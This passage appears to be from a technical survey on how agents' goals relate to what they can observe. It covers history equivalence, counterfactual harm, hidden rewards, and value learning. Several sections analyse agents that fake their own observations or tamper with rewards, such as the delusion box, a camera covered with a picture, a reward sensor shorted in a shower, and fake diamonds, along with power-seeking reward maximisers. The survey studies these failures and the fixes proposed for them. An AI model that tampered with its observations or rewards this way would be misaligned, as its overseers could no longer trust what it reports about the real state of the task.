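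They define harm as how much better off a person would have been under a default action, counting only cases where the default would have been better. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms none. Treatment 2 saves 40% but kills 10% who would otherwise have lived, so both have the same survival rate. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between them, while one that gives harm extra weight chooses Treatment 1.

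An agent with the same goal may need to act differently in history-equivalent boxes. Suppose a display of 1 is worth one point, pressing L earns a bonus of 0.1, and R is the default. On average, L earns 0.1 more than R in both boxes. In the early-coin box, half the time L shows 0 where R would have shown 1. Each time, the agent loses one point but gains the 0.1 bonus, so the expected harm of L is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In the box that shows the same coin whichever button the agent presses, L does no harm. An agent that subtracts expected harm from expected points should therefore press R in the early-coin box and L in the other.

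Definitions of harm also differ. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts some cases as harm even though the alternative would have turned out equally badly, if the alternative would have turned out better with some other event held fixed.

Regret is the gap between the best result available and the result the agent got, so its size depends on what the other actions would have produced. Koch and Imai (2025) point out in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that an agent comparing actions can ignore any part of a loss that is the same for every action. The best available result is the same for every action, so the action with the lowest expected regret is the one with the highest expected result, which the agent can learn from histories.

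The general theorem covers losses that can depend on the outcomes of all the actions. Even ideal experimental data determine the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of just one action, plus possibly a term that is the same for every action.

They illustrate the boundary with a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. A penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released is additive, because it depends on only one unseen outcome. A penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented is not additive, because it depends on two outcomes for the same person. So a goal can refer to what would have happened and still treat history-equivalent environments alike.

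### Is shared randomness a fact or a convention?

A POMDP gives probabilities for each state and action, but not the joint probabilities of what two copies would see, so Armstrong has to add a rule, and other rules are possible. *counterfactuals on pomdp* works out the probable hidden state when the copies diverge, then draws fresh randomness for what follows. Oberst and Sontag add a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, choose the outcome with the highest total, and reuse the same random numbers for every action. They prefer this rule because it avoids odd results such as the switch from state 2 to state 3 when a′ makes state 3 less likely than a does, but they say that data cannot test it.

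The rules disagree about how often two copies at the "middle" state of the late-coin box see different displays:

| Rule | Both press L | One presses L, the other R |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 0 | 1/2 |
| *counterfactuals on pomdp* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Oberst and Sontag | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong's rule also has awkward results. In the early-coin box, copies that begin with different buttons get separate coins, although nothing in the description of the box suggests there are two coins. In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid doubted that counterfactual claims of this kind are meaningful.

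The objection is correct that such claims can't be inferred from an ordinary POMDP, but it is weaker when the randomness has a known source. If a simulator stores its random numbers, a researcher can rerun it with the same numbers and the other button to see what would have happened. The same would be true of a predictor that simulates the agent. If the source is a real coin inside a box, anyone who can open the box and knows how the buttons work can also find out what the other button would have done.

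In such cases the modeller can put the source of the randomness into the start state. All three rules then agree, because nothing random remains after the start. Armstrong's theorem shows that this is possible for any finite number of turns. But many deterministic environments fit the same histories, and to choose one, the modeller must assume how the chance events are connected.

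## Goals defined over what the agent perceives

An agent's goal determines which differences between environments matter to it. The simplest goals are functions of the history, meaning that they score an interaction only by the agent's actions and observations. History equivalence is the right standard for these goals, so the early-coin and late-coin boxes count as one environment. The standing objection to such goals is that an agent may make the world look better instead of improving it.

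### Why history equivalence fits these goals

Let u be a goal that gives a score to every history of m steps. The expected utility of policy π in environment ν is

V(π, ν, u) = Σₕ P(h | π, ν) × u(h)

with the sum over all such histories. If ν and ν′ are history equivalent, each history has the same probability in both, so the two sums match term by term. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility in both environments, whatever u is.

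Conversely, suppose every policy has the same expected utility in ν and ν′ for every bounded u. For any history h, let u equal 1 if the interaction begins with h and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that it produces h, so this probability is the same in both environments. Since this holds for every h, the environments are history equivalent.

For this class of goals, then, history equivalence draws the right distinctions, because it separates two environments exactly when at least one goal in the class would value them differently. For example, suppose an agent earns a point for the history "L, blank, L, 1". The early-coin box with a biased coin and the fair late-coin box differ for this agent, because pressing L twice is worth 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

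An agent with one particular goal can often ignore more differences between environments. If it cares only about the first display, the biased box is as good as the fair one. Some goals are not defined over the agent's history alone. Expected harm, for instance, also depends on what the other button would have shown.

The same sum also covers environments that match only approximately. If, under a given policy, the probability of every event differs by at most δ between the two environments, then the policy's value under any goal with scores between 0 and 1 also differs by at most δ.

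### From AIXI's rewards to general utilities

AIXI's goal is a function of the history. It adds up the rewards in the agent's observations, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the time step:

u(h) = γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

The weights are never negative and have a finite total, so the sum stays finite even if the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous utility function in place of this sum, and the observations no longer need to include rewards. They do this partly because they worry that an agent built to maximise reward would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give.

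A utility function is continuous if any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent that first takes action 1 at step t receives a reward of 1 − 1/t and no other reward. Waiting one more step always makes the reward slightly larger, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing.

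The equivalence proof also holds for endless histories. The probabilities of finite histories determine the probabilities of all events in an endless interaction, so history-equivalent environments still give each policy the same expected utility. The goal that assigns utility 1 to histories beginning with h is continuous, since it depends only on the first few steps, so the other half of the proof also holds.

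When a history may end early, the designer must decide how to value the ending. If the missing probability is a chance that the agent dies, the designer assigns utilities to finite histories too and computes expected utility as usual. If it is a gap in the model's predictions, Wyeth and Hutter consider every way of filling the gap and use the one with the lowest expected utility, which they calculate with the Choquet integral. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst way to fill a gap is with rewards of 0 forever, so both readings give AIXI's usual value.

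They can disagree when 0 is not a possible reward. Recall the environment where action 2 pays 2 instead of 1 but ends the interaction half the time. If ending means death, action 1 is the better choice (1 against 2/3, with weights of 2⁻ᵗ). But if the shortfall is a gap in the predictions, the worst the agent can imagine is a reward of 1 at every later step, because 1 is the smallest reward there is. The value of action 2 becomes

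Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ × (1 + 2⁻ᵗ) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3

and the agent should choose it. Negative rewards cause a different disagreement. An agent that treats the shortfall as death would welcome it if all its rewards were negative, since death stops the losses. An agent that assumes the worst would not.

Both directions of the proof hold under either reading, because the goal that assigns utility 1 to histories beginning with h and 0 to all others still has expected utility equal to the probability of h.

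### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what happens when an agent can rewrite its own observations. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" between that inner environment and the agent. Each action combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a small program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the inner environment produces, and the agent observes the result. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged.

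They considered four agents that differ in what they value:

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | the reward in each observation | yes, to show the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal seeker | reaching a goal, defined by observations, as early as possible | yes, to show the observations that count as success |
| Prediction seeker | predicting its next observation correctly | yes, to show a sequence it can predict |
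| Knowledge seeker | histories that it thought improbable | not consistently |

They argue that the reward seeker will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ its average reward when it doesn't use the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step. Not using it gives at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), assuming the agent would earn the full reward in a world with no box. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 for r̄ = 0.5. Exploration can bring p as close to 1 as needed.

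The goal seeker needs less evidence because its utility halves with every step of delay. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal and two to fake it, it prefers the box once p exceeds 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%. A reward seeker can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, but the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace what they see, which leaves them blind.

The knowledge seeker wants observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and the output of a program it wrote itself rules out very little. Ring and Orseau concluded that this kind of agent might be the best basis for general AI. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the argument holds only if the box cannot produce truly random observations, since those would surprise the agent too. He also objects that the knowledge seeker's goal is very specialised.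 People who build an agent usually want it to do something other than learn.

### Improved, or only displayed as improved

The delusion box combines two problems, and history utilities can solve only one of them. Suppose a robot is meant to clean a floor that it sees through a camera. It can scrub the floor or tape a picture of a clean floor over the lens. The camera image is the same either way, so a goal that depends only on observations must score both actions the same. A history utility also depends on actions, so it can score the history "scrub, clean" differently from "tape, clean".

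Suppose the robot has a can of solvent that dissolves the dirt in one world but only bleaches it to the colour of the floor in another. If nothing the robot can do would ever reveal the difference, the two worlds are history equivalent. By the proof above, spraying then has the same expected utility in both worlds under every goal over histories, so no such goal can rank the clean floor above the one that only looks clean.

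The assumption that nothing reveals the difference is strong. If the robot could wipe the floor with a white cloth and look at the cloth, the worlds would not be equivalent, and its goal could require that the cloth stay clean. So history utilities can reward any improvement that the robot could confirm with an available test.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove how much an agent can lose when no test is available. Their agent sees its state and a reward, but a faulty sensor may have changed the reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 both in the shower and when it bakes a cake. The true reward might be 1 for baking and 0 for the shower, or the reverse. If the robot bakes for k of t steps and showers for the rest, it loses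 t − k points in the first case and k in the second, so it loses at least t/2 in one of them.

The general proof pairs every environment with a twin that replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the sensor's fault so that the observed reward stays the same. The two are history equivalent, so a policy behaves identically in both. Suppose that over t steps in the original, a policy earns G true points, the best policy earns M, and the worst earns m. The policy then falls short of the best by M − G. In the twin, it earns t − G and the best policy earns t − m, so it falls short by G − m. The two shortfalls add up to M − m, the most any policy could lose, so one of them must be at least half of M − m.

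This result assumes that any sensor fault is possible, but a designer usually knows more. They may know, for example, that the sensor works in the laboratory or that only a few states can corrupt it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show that agents which reason correctly from such assumptions can still do almost as badly as possible. Extra sources of information about the true reward, such as watching a human act, worked better. In terms of equivalence, extra information helps when it gives the twins different histories.

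### Penalising the act of tampering

In Ring and Orseau's set-up, the program for the box is part of the agent's action, so it appears in the history. A designer could therefore use a utility function that is zero after the agent sends any program that changes its observations. An agent maximizing this utility would not use the box to change what it observes.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward function that depends on the whole history can give reward only if the agent has followed that policy so far, so the agent gains nothing by tampering. In their example, an agent on a grid should push a diamond into a goal area, but it sees only four squares at a time. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its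 own view. A reward that counts visible diamonds in the goal area encourages the agent to fill its view with fakes and walk there. A history-based reward can instead be given only for moving one step up, then one step right, and then standing still, which pushes the real diamond into the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues admit that this is hardly practical. Anyone who can write down the right policy could install it directly, without a reward. A useful goal has to let the agent choose its method and exclude only tampering, so the designer must recognise every form of tampering in advance. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, argues that the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty. No penalty helps in the solvent example, because the forbidden act in one world is the right act in the other.

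### Scoring the agent's model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment, including hidden states, and then score what the model implies about those states. If q is the learned model and z a possible sequence of its hidden states, the utility of a history is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

A good model includes the delusion box. It therefore predicts that a faked observation will carry no information about the hidden states, so faking cannot make the agent believe that things have improved.

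Hibbard's main example has three hidden true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it earns a point whenever it guesses r correctly. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, so an agent that watches s always knows r one step later. The agent can also replace its view with values of its choice. But s follows a fixed rule only 99% of the time, and an agent with a faked view misses the exceptions, so its guesses gradually become worthless. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model never fakes its view. In another example, the agent predicts a variable it can see, and averages 0.875 points per step if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it doesn't.

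Both examples reward accurate guesses, which makes honest observation valuable from the start. Hibbard notes that this incentive disappears in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model has nothing more to learn by looking. The agent still gains nothing by faking its observations, but it no longer loses anything either. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, for example as "the variable that I cannot observe", and the description may match nothing in the model or several things.

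Everitt and colleagues examine a similar scheme, in which the reward depends on the agent's belief state. It works only if the reward function can decode the beliefs. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order of the two numbers. The reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed.

They also observe that a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so a reward based on the history can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. The same limit applies to Hibbard's formula, because u(h) depends only on h once the designer has fixed the prior and the method of learning. In the two solvent worlds, the robot would learn the same model from the same history and reach the same conclusion about the floor, which would be wrong in one of the worlds.

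### Learning the goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one. The agent updates the probability of each function as evidence comes in, and scores a history by the average

u(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats rewards as the output of a sensor that may be deluded. It separates an inner reward from the observed one and describes each state by a function that turns the first into the second. The agent uses the observed reward as evidence about its true goal, so a high reward has no value in itself. In a fully deluded state, the function returns the same number whatever the inner reward is. An agent that knows it is in such a state can learn nothing about its true goal from the reward, so it has no reason to go there for evidence.

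The weakness is in the evidence, because an agent can steer the learning process towards values that are easy to satisfy, much as the child in the grid world asked whichever parent stood nearer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies such agents and constructs one that is indifferent to which values it ends up with, and so has no motive to steer. But Dewey's average is again a function of the history, so it cannot separate the solvent worlds either. Even if the agent is certain that it should want a clean floor, it still has no evidence about whether the floor is clean.

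Human feedback can supply some of the missing information. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that controls its camera but not the messages from a person who trains its reward function. If the person reports that the floor is dirty, the reward falls, and the agent must either clean the floor or find a new trick. This makes the solvent worlds distinguishable if the person can tell bleached dirt from a clean floor; otherwise, they remain equivalent.

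### Translating a goal about the world

Everitt and Hutter also show how to turn a goal about hidden states into a goal about histories. If u̇ scores the sequence of states, then

ũ(h) = E[u̇ | h]

is its expected score given the history. Averaging ũ over histories gives the same result as averaging u̇ over states, so in an environment with known hidden states, every policy has the same expected utility under both goals.

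However, the translation depends on those hidden states as well as on the probabilities of histories. For the robot, "spray, clean" translates to 1 if the solvent dissolves dirt and to 0 if it bleaches it. A designer who gives the first possibility a probability of 0.9 would score the history at 0.9. If scrubbing always works but scores 0.8, after subtracting 0.2 for time and effort, the robot should spray. If the designer's probability were 0.7 instead, the robot should scrub. No observation the robot makes can change this probability, because both worlds produce the same observations.

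## Goals defined over states the agent cannot see

A designer who wants the floor to be clean, not just to look clean from the agent's history, can attach rewards to the hidden states. Merging history-equivalent models then leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, as long as the expected hidden reward given each history stays the same. But merging can hide how much reward the agent loses by not seeing the hidden state, and it discards states that a new sensor might detect or a later goal might depend on.

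### Expected hidden reward

Suppose each hidden state s has a reward R(s) that the agent may never observe. The agent's utility is the total of these rewards over time, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, considers replacing each hidden reward with its expectation given the history:

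r̄(h) = E[R(s) | h]

Here s is the state after h. If the agent is unsure which environment it is in, the expectation also averages over the candidates, weighted by their probability given h.

This is Everitt and Hutter's translation of a hidden goal into a goal over histories, applied to one step at a time. As before, averaging over histories gives the same result as averaging over states:

E[R(sₜ) | π] = Σₕ P(h | π) × r̄(h)

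with the sum over histories of t steps. The policy affects P(h | π) but not r̄(h), for the same reason that it does not affect the belief state. Every policy therefore keeps its expected utility, and the best policies are still the best.

For example, suppose an agent earns a point if the coin in the early-coin box lands heads, so "heads" is worth 1 and the other states 0. After one press, r̄ is 1/2. To use the late-coin box as a model instead, we give "middle" a reward of 1/2. Every policy then has an expected reward of 1/2 in both models. But we can't use later observations to revise the reward in the smaller model, so if the agent presses L again and sees a 1, only the early-coin model implies that it earned the whole point.

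Replacing rewards with their expected values only works when the agent's utility is the sum of those rewards. Suppose a hidden fair coin sets two rewards, either both to 0 or both to 1, and the utility is the square of their total. The total is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the expected utility is 2. Squaring the total of the two expected rewards gives only 1. A goal like this requires taking the expectation of the whole utility.

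An agent that estimates r̄ incorrectly can behave oddly. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) simulated a robot that gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. It sees its reward only on steps when it uses monitoring, which carries a penalty of 0.2, but the rewards it doesn't see still count. One version treated unseen rewards as 0, so it used monitoring all the time because watering seemed worthless without it. Another learned only from the rewards it saw and used monitoring whenever it watered a plant. A third trained a neural network to predict the unseen rewards, which amounts to estimating r̄. It soon stopped using monitoring and converged to the best policy.

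### Why regret changes

An agent's Bayesian regret is the expected gap between its total reward and that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Kosoy gives a small example in which replacing hidden rewards with their expectations reduces this gap to zero.

A machine has two buttons, plus and minus, and a display that is always blank. It starts in a neutral state worth 1/2. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to a good state worth 1 and minus to a bad state worth 0. Under the other, the buttons have the opposite effects. The agent gives each hypothesis probability 1/2.

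The display never provides any evidence, so the odds stay even forever. Whatever the agent presses, it expects 1/2 per step, for a total of 1/2 × 1/(1 − γ). An informed agent presses the right button every time and earns 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the totals are:

| Rewards used | Agent | Informed agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rewards | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected rewards given the history | 5 | 5 | 0 |

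In the second row, the informed agent knows what each button does but scores the same as an agent that doesn't, because r̄ is 1/2 after every history.

A regret of 0 fairly describes the agent's choices, since no policy available to it does better. The 4.5 measures how much the agent would gain if someone told it the answer, which a designer needs to know when deciding whether to pay for another sensor. As γ approaches 1, the loss per step approaches 1/2, so more experience doesn't help.

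The two hypotheses are history equivalent. If we compare only observations, all their states are also bisimilar, because every state shows a blank forever. Bisimilar states can therefore differ on a hidden goal unless the bisimulation also compares rewards.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe a classification of similar problems, in which the agent sees the state but not always the reward. A problem is solvable if a single policy is optimal for every reward function the agent cannot rule out, and unsolvable otherwise. Kosoy's example resembles the unsolvable kind, because always pressing plus is the best policy under one hypothesis and the worst under the other.

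One response is to give every reward that the agent can never observe its lowest possible value, then look for the best policy, as Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) do in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In their illustration, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which, so under this pessimistic rule it goes up. An agent that maximises expected utility might go left if it thought the chest likely enough. The pessimistic rule needs no prior, but it doesn't help in Kosoy's example, where neither button's reward is ever visible and so both get the lowest value.

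Another response is to assume that unseen rewards resemble those the agent has seen. With this assumption, Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot could reach near-optimal policies in some formally unsolvable problems, but in others it extrapolated wrongly and behaved badly. The assumption acts as a prior, and the robot can't tell from its observations when it is false.

An agent that does well at hidden goals must therefore have information that its history didn't supply. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a general result of this kind using goals that work like bets. Suppose an action in one hidden state leads to a second hidden state with probability 0.3. The agent uses its first action to bet either that this will happen at most three times in the next ten attempts or that it will happen more often. It can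 then act at random, because there is no time limit and random actions eventually produce ten attempts.

The first bet wins with probability 0.65, so an agent that knows the environment chooses it. If we lower the threshold from three to two, the probability falls to 0.38 and the agent switches to the other bet. We can roughly infer the agent's estimate of the hidden probability from the threshold at which it switches. This works even if all states look alike, so that the agent never finds out whether it won. As Cifuentes points out, an agent can be optimal for goals about observations without knowing such hidden probabilities.

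### Matching rewards along with states

Bisimulation preserves goals defined over hidden states if we label each state with its reward. Two states can then be in the same group only if they have the same reward and meet the usual joint condition on observations and next groups. If two models have bisimilar starting states in this sense, every policy has the same expected utility in both.

The proof uses a modified environment that also prints, at each step, the label of the state it is leaving. Labelled bisimulation in the original environment is ordinary bisimulation in the modified one, so bisimilar starting states give the same probabilities of histories under every policy. This includes policies that ignore the printed labels, which are the only policies the real agent can follow. Under these policies, actions, observations and labels have the same joint probabilities in both models,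 so any utility that depends only on them, including the squared total, has the same expected value.

Labelled bisimulation is sufficient, but not necessary, for every policy to have the same expected reward in both models. If "heads" is worth 1 and "middle" is worth 1/2, the two coin boxes are not bisimilar, yet every policy has an expected reward of half a point in both. It is enough that each history has the same probability in both models and each possible history has the same r̄(h) in both, because both factors in the sum for expected reward are then equal at every step.

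The stricter match is useful to a designer who may change something later. Suppose a display of 1 is worth a point, and someone fits the early-coin box with a window that lets the agent see the coin after the first press. The agent can now choose the matching button and win every time. In the late-coin box, the window shows a coin that nobody has flipped yet, and the agent still wins half the time. Someone who had kept only the three-state model could not have predicted that the window was worth half a point. (If the agent could fit the window itself, the boxes would not have been history equivalent in the first place.)

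This protection does not extend to new sensors, which may detect a difference between two bisimilar states with the same label. A model that has merged those states cannot predict the sensor's readings.

### Rewards that an experiment could estimate

In Kosoy's example, the good and bad states have different rewards but no observable difference. Her own solution is to restrict the goals instead of refining the models. She compares two things that Alice, a donor in Dominica, might value. One is the welfare of people in Africa, which someone could measure even though Alice will never see those people. The other is a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no difference to anything else. Kosoy's restriction allows the first goal and excludes the second.

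She attaches rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state consists only of the probabilities of observations under all future actions. A causal state is the instrumental state that an environment is in after some history. She defines instrumental states by length, starting with a state of length 0, which contains nothing. For each action, a state of length n + 1 specifies the probability of each observation and the state of length n that follows it. An instrumental state of infinite length is a complete environment, so there is one for every possible environment.

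For a simple case, take states that show 0 or 1 on the next press and only blanks afterwards. Two numbers describe such a state, the probability of a 1 after L and the probability of a 1 after R, so these states fill a square:

| State | Probability of 1 after L | Probability of 1 after R |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 1/2 |

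"Middle" is both the even mixture of "heads" and "tails" and the even mixture of "always 1" and "always 0". No experiment can distinguish these two lotteries from each other or from "middle".

Kosoy therefore requires the reward to be affine, which means that a mixture is worth the average of its parts:

R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = pR(θ) + (1 − p)R(θ′)

An agent that maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. If it valued a state differently from a lottery it cannot distinguish from that state, its reward would again depend on something unobservable. In the square, this rule means that the rewards of "heads" and "tails" must have the same sum as those of "always 1" and "always 0". A goal that gives a reward of 1 when the two buttons would give opposite displays, and 0 otherwise, breaks the rule, because "middle" would have to be worth both 1 and 0. The rule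 therefore also excludes some goals about what the other button would have shown.

Merging history-equivalent models loses nothing for rewards that obey the rule. After a history h, the agent's belief is a mixture of hidden states, and its expected reward r̄(h) is the reward of the mixed instrumental state. That state consists of the observation probabilities after h, which are the same in every history-equivalent model. The histories alone therefore determine r̄(h), and "middle" doesn't need a separately chosen reward.

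Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous, so that behaviour in the distant future has little effect on it. She states in Theorem 1 that the continuous affine rewards are exactly the ones that some experiment can estimate without bias. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in every environment, together with a rule that assigns a bounded score to the resulting record. A state's reward is the expected score of the experiment when it starts in that state.

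It is easier to show that every experiment defines such a reward. Under a fixed policy, the probability of each record in a mixture of two states is the same mixture of its probabilities in the two states, so the expected score is affine. The expected score is also continuous because, in every environment, the experiment is unlikely to run past some large number of steps.

In the other direction, a reward may depend on what several actions would do, but the experimenter can take only one of them from a given state. Kosoy solves this problem by choosing the action at random. Suppose the reward is 3/4 of the probability of a 1 after L, plus 1/4 of the probability of a 1 after R. The agent presses L with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4, and uses the display as the score. The expected score is exactly the reward. Kosoy extends this by induction to rewards that depend on n steps. She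 approximates any other reward by a series of such rewards with ever smaller corrections, and the experimenter chooses at random which term to estimate.

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. In this example "heads" is worth 3/4, but a single run scores either 0 or 1. The experiment may also destroy what it measures. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy uses levers to control mechanical arms in a closed box of scrap metal, and the sounds from inside give only hints about the result. Clippy can open a shutter to look, but this makes the arms thrash and ruin whatever they have made. It can therefore open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements work, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

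Restricting rewards in this way makes learning possible. Kosoy proves a bound for agents that see every state but don't know what the states mean, such as a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. If every mistake is reversible and the experiments have bounded expected length, regret per step is at most proportional to the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)). Regret per step therefore goes to zero as γ approaches 1, whereas in the machine with the blank display it approaches 1/2.

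### The death of the agent

Kosoy points out that her definition has trouble with an agent's death. Interactions in her framework never end, so the simplest way to represent death is a special observation that appears at every step after the agent dies and never before. All deaths then lead to one instrumental state with one reward. A bodyguard robot therefore could not prefer being destroyed by a bullet it blocked to save its client over being destroyed for nothing. A higher reward for death would not help, because it would make pointless destruction equally attractive.

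Kosoy considers three ways around this. First, the agent could model itself as a ghost that keeps receiving observations but can no longer affect anything. Deaths with different consequences would then be different instrumental states, but she considers this too fragile to guarantee reasonable behaviour. Second, the designer could allow unobservable rewards after death, but would lose the learning guarantee. Third, the agent could have an outside adviser who knows which sacrifices are worthwhile. Rewards for living states would still have to be instrumental, but rewards for dead states could be arbitrary. She thinks a regret bound is plausible for this arrangement but has not proved one.

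### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Instrumental rewards apply to every model automatically. But designers usually write a goal in terms of one model's states, and the agent may later adopt a better model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, and its new model may not contain atoms.

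De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. A second map, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, goes from old states to new ones. He chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible:

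- To predict the effect of an action in the new model, translate the state with φ, apply the old model's transition, and translate back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's own transition. The same should hold with the models reversed.
- Translating a state into the other model should give nearly the same observation probabilities.

This is an approximate version of bisimulation. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. A hill-climbing program then adjusts the maps to reduce the total. (The formula as printed applies an extra map to the observation matrices, whose dimensions do not allow it, but the accompanying text gives the correct comparison.)

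He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs was:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
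| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, probability about 1/2 each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The maps work less well for prediction. If the agent moves right from cell 3, it is certain to reach cell 4, but predicting through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end a probability of 0.50.

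De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and observations. He leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors.

He also requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. Suppose an agent using Kosoy's machine believes that plus leads to the good state, then switches to the hypothesis that plus leads to the bad one. The two models have the same structure, so an exact match pairs the old good state with the new bad state, because each is the state that plus leads to in its model. The agent keeps pressing plus, which is correct under its translated goal. But if the names "good" and "bad" refer to something real outside the model, the translation has reversed the goal.

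Kosoy doubts that de Blanc's maps always give an instrumental reward. If one new state behaves exactly like an even mixture of two others, its reward should be the average of theirs, but his criterion doesn't ensure this. She suggests keeping the rewards of the original states fixed and extending them to all other instrumental states, perhaps by choosing the experiment and scoring rule with the shortest program. She leaves the details to future work.

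### Caring about things one will never observe

A realist about values would object that people care about many things they cannot check. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person can only infer. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. They want the friend to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe it.

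This causes trouble for an AI that tries to learn what people want. Wentworth imagines one that asks a person to rank possible worlds from pictures. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, which appears in the pictures only if the news covered it. The person gives low ranks to the worlds with visible mass graves, so the AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

Inferring people's goals from their behaviour has a similar weakness. A person's choices depend on expected utility given what they know, so two utility functions with the same expectations lead to the same behaviour. An observer also can't tell from someone's choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices can't affect. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour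 alone.

Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the latent variables in a person's model of the world correspond to in the world itself or in another model. An AI that plans with the person's model inherits its mistakes. If the AI uses a better model instead, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about. For instance, someone may value the happiness of ghosts, but no accurate model contains ghosts.

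Kosoy's restriction excludes fewer of these values than it may seem to. An instrumental reward requires that the agent could run some experiment, even if it never does. It can cover the welfare of strangers, and of the missing friend if a search could find that friend. It does not cover a friend who died leaving no trace, or a difference between the two solvent worlds that no test could reveal. The realist can reply that such things still matter, and that expected utility is well defined for them once the agent has a prior. That is true, but no evidence will correct that prior, so the agent can no more improve than it can at the machine with the blank display.

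A more recent paper, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), gives a condition under which a latent variable in one model is sure to have a counterpart in another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and each has latent variables that make the two parts independent once the latents are known. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when either part alone is also enough to determine her latent.

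The condition is sufficient because any information that appears in both parts must also be contained in whatever explains their connection, including Bob's latent. It is necessary because Bob could use either part as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each part.

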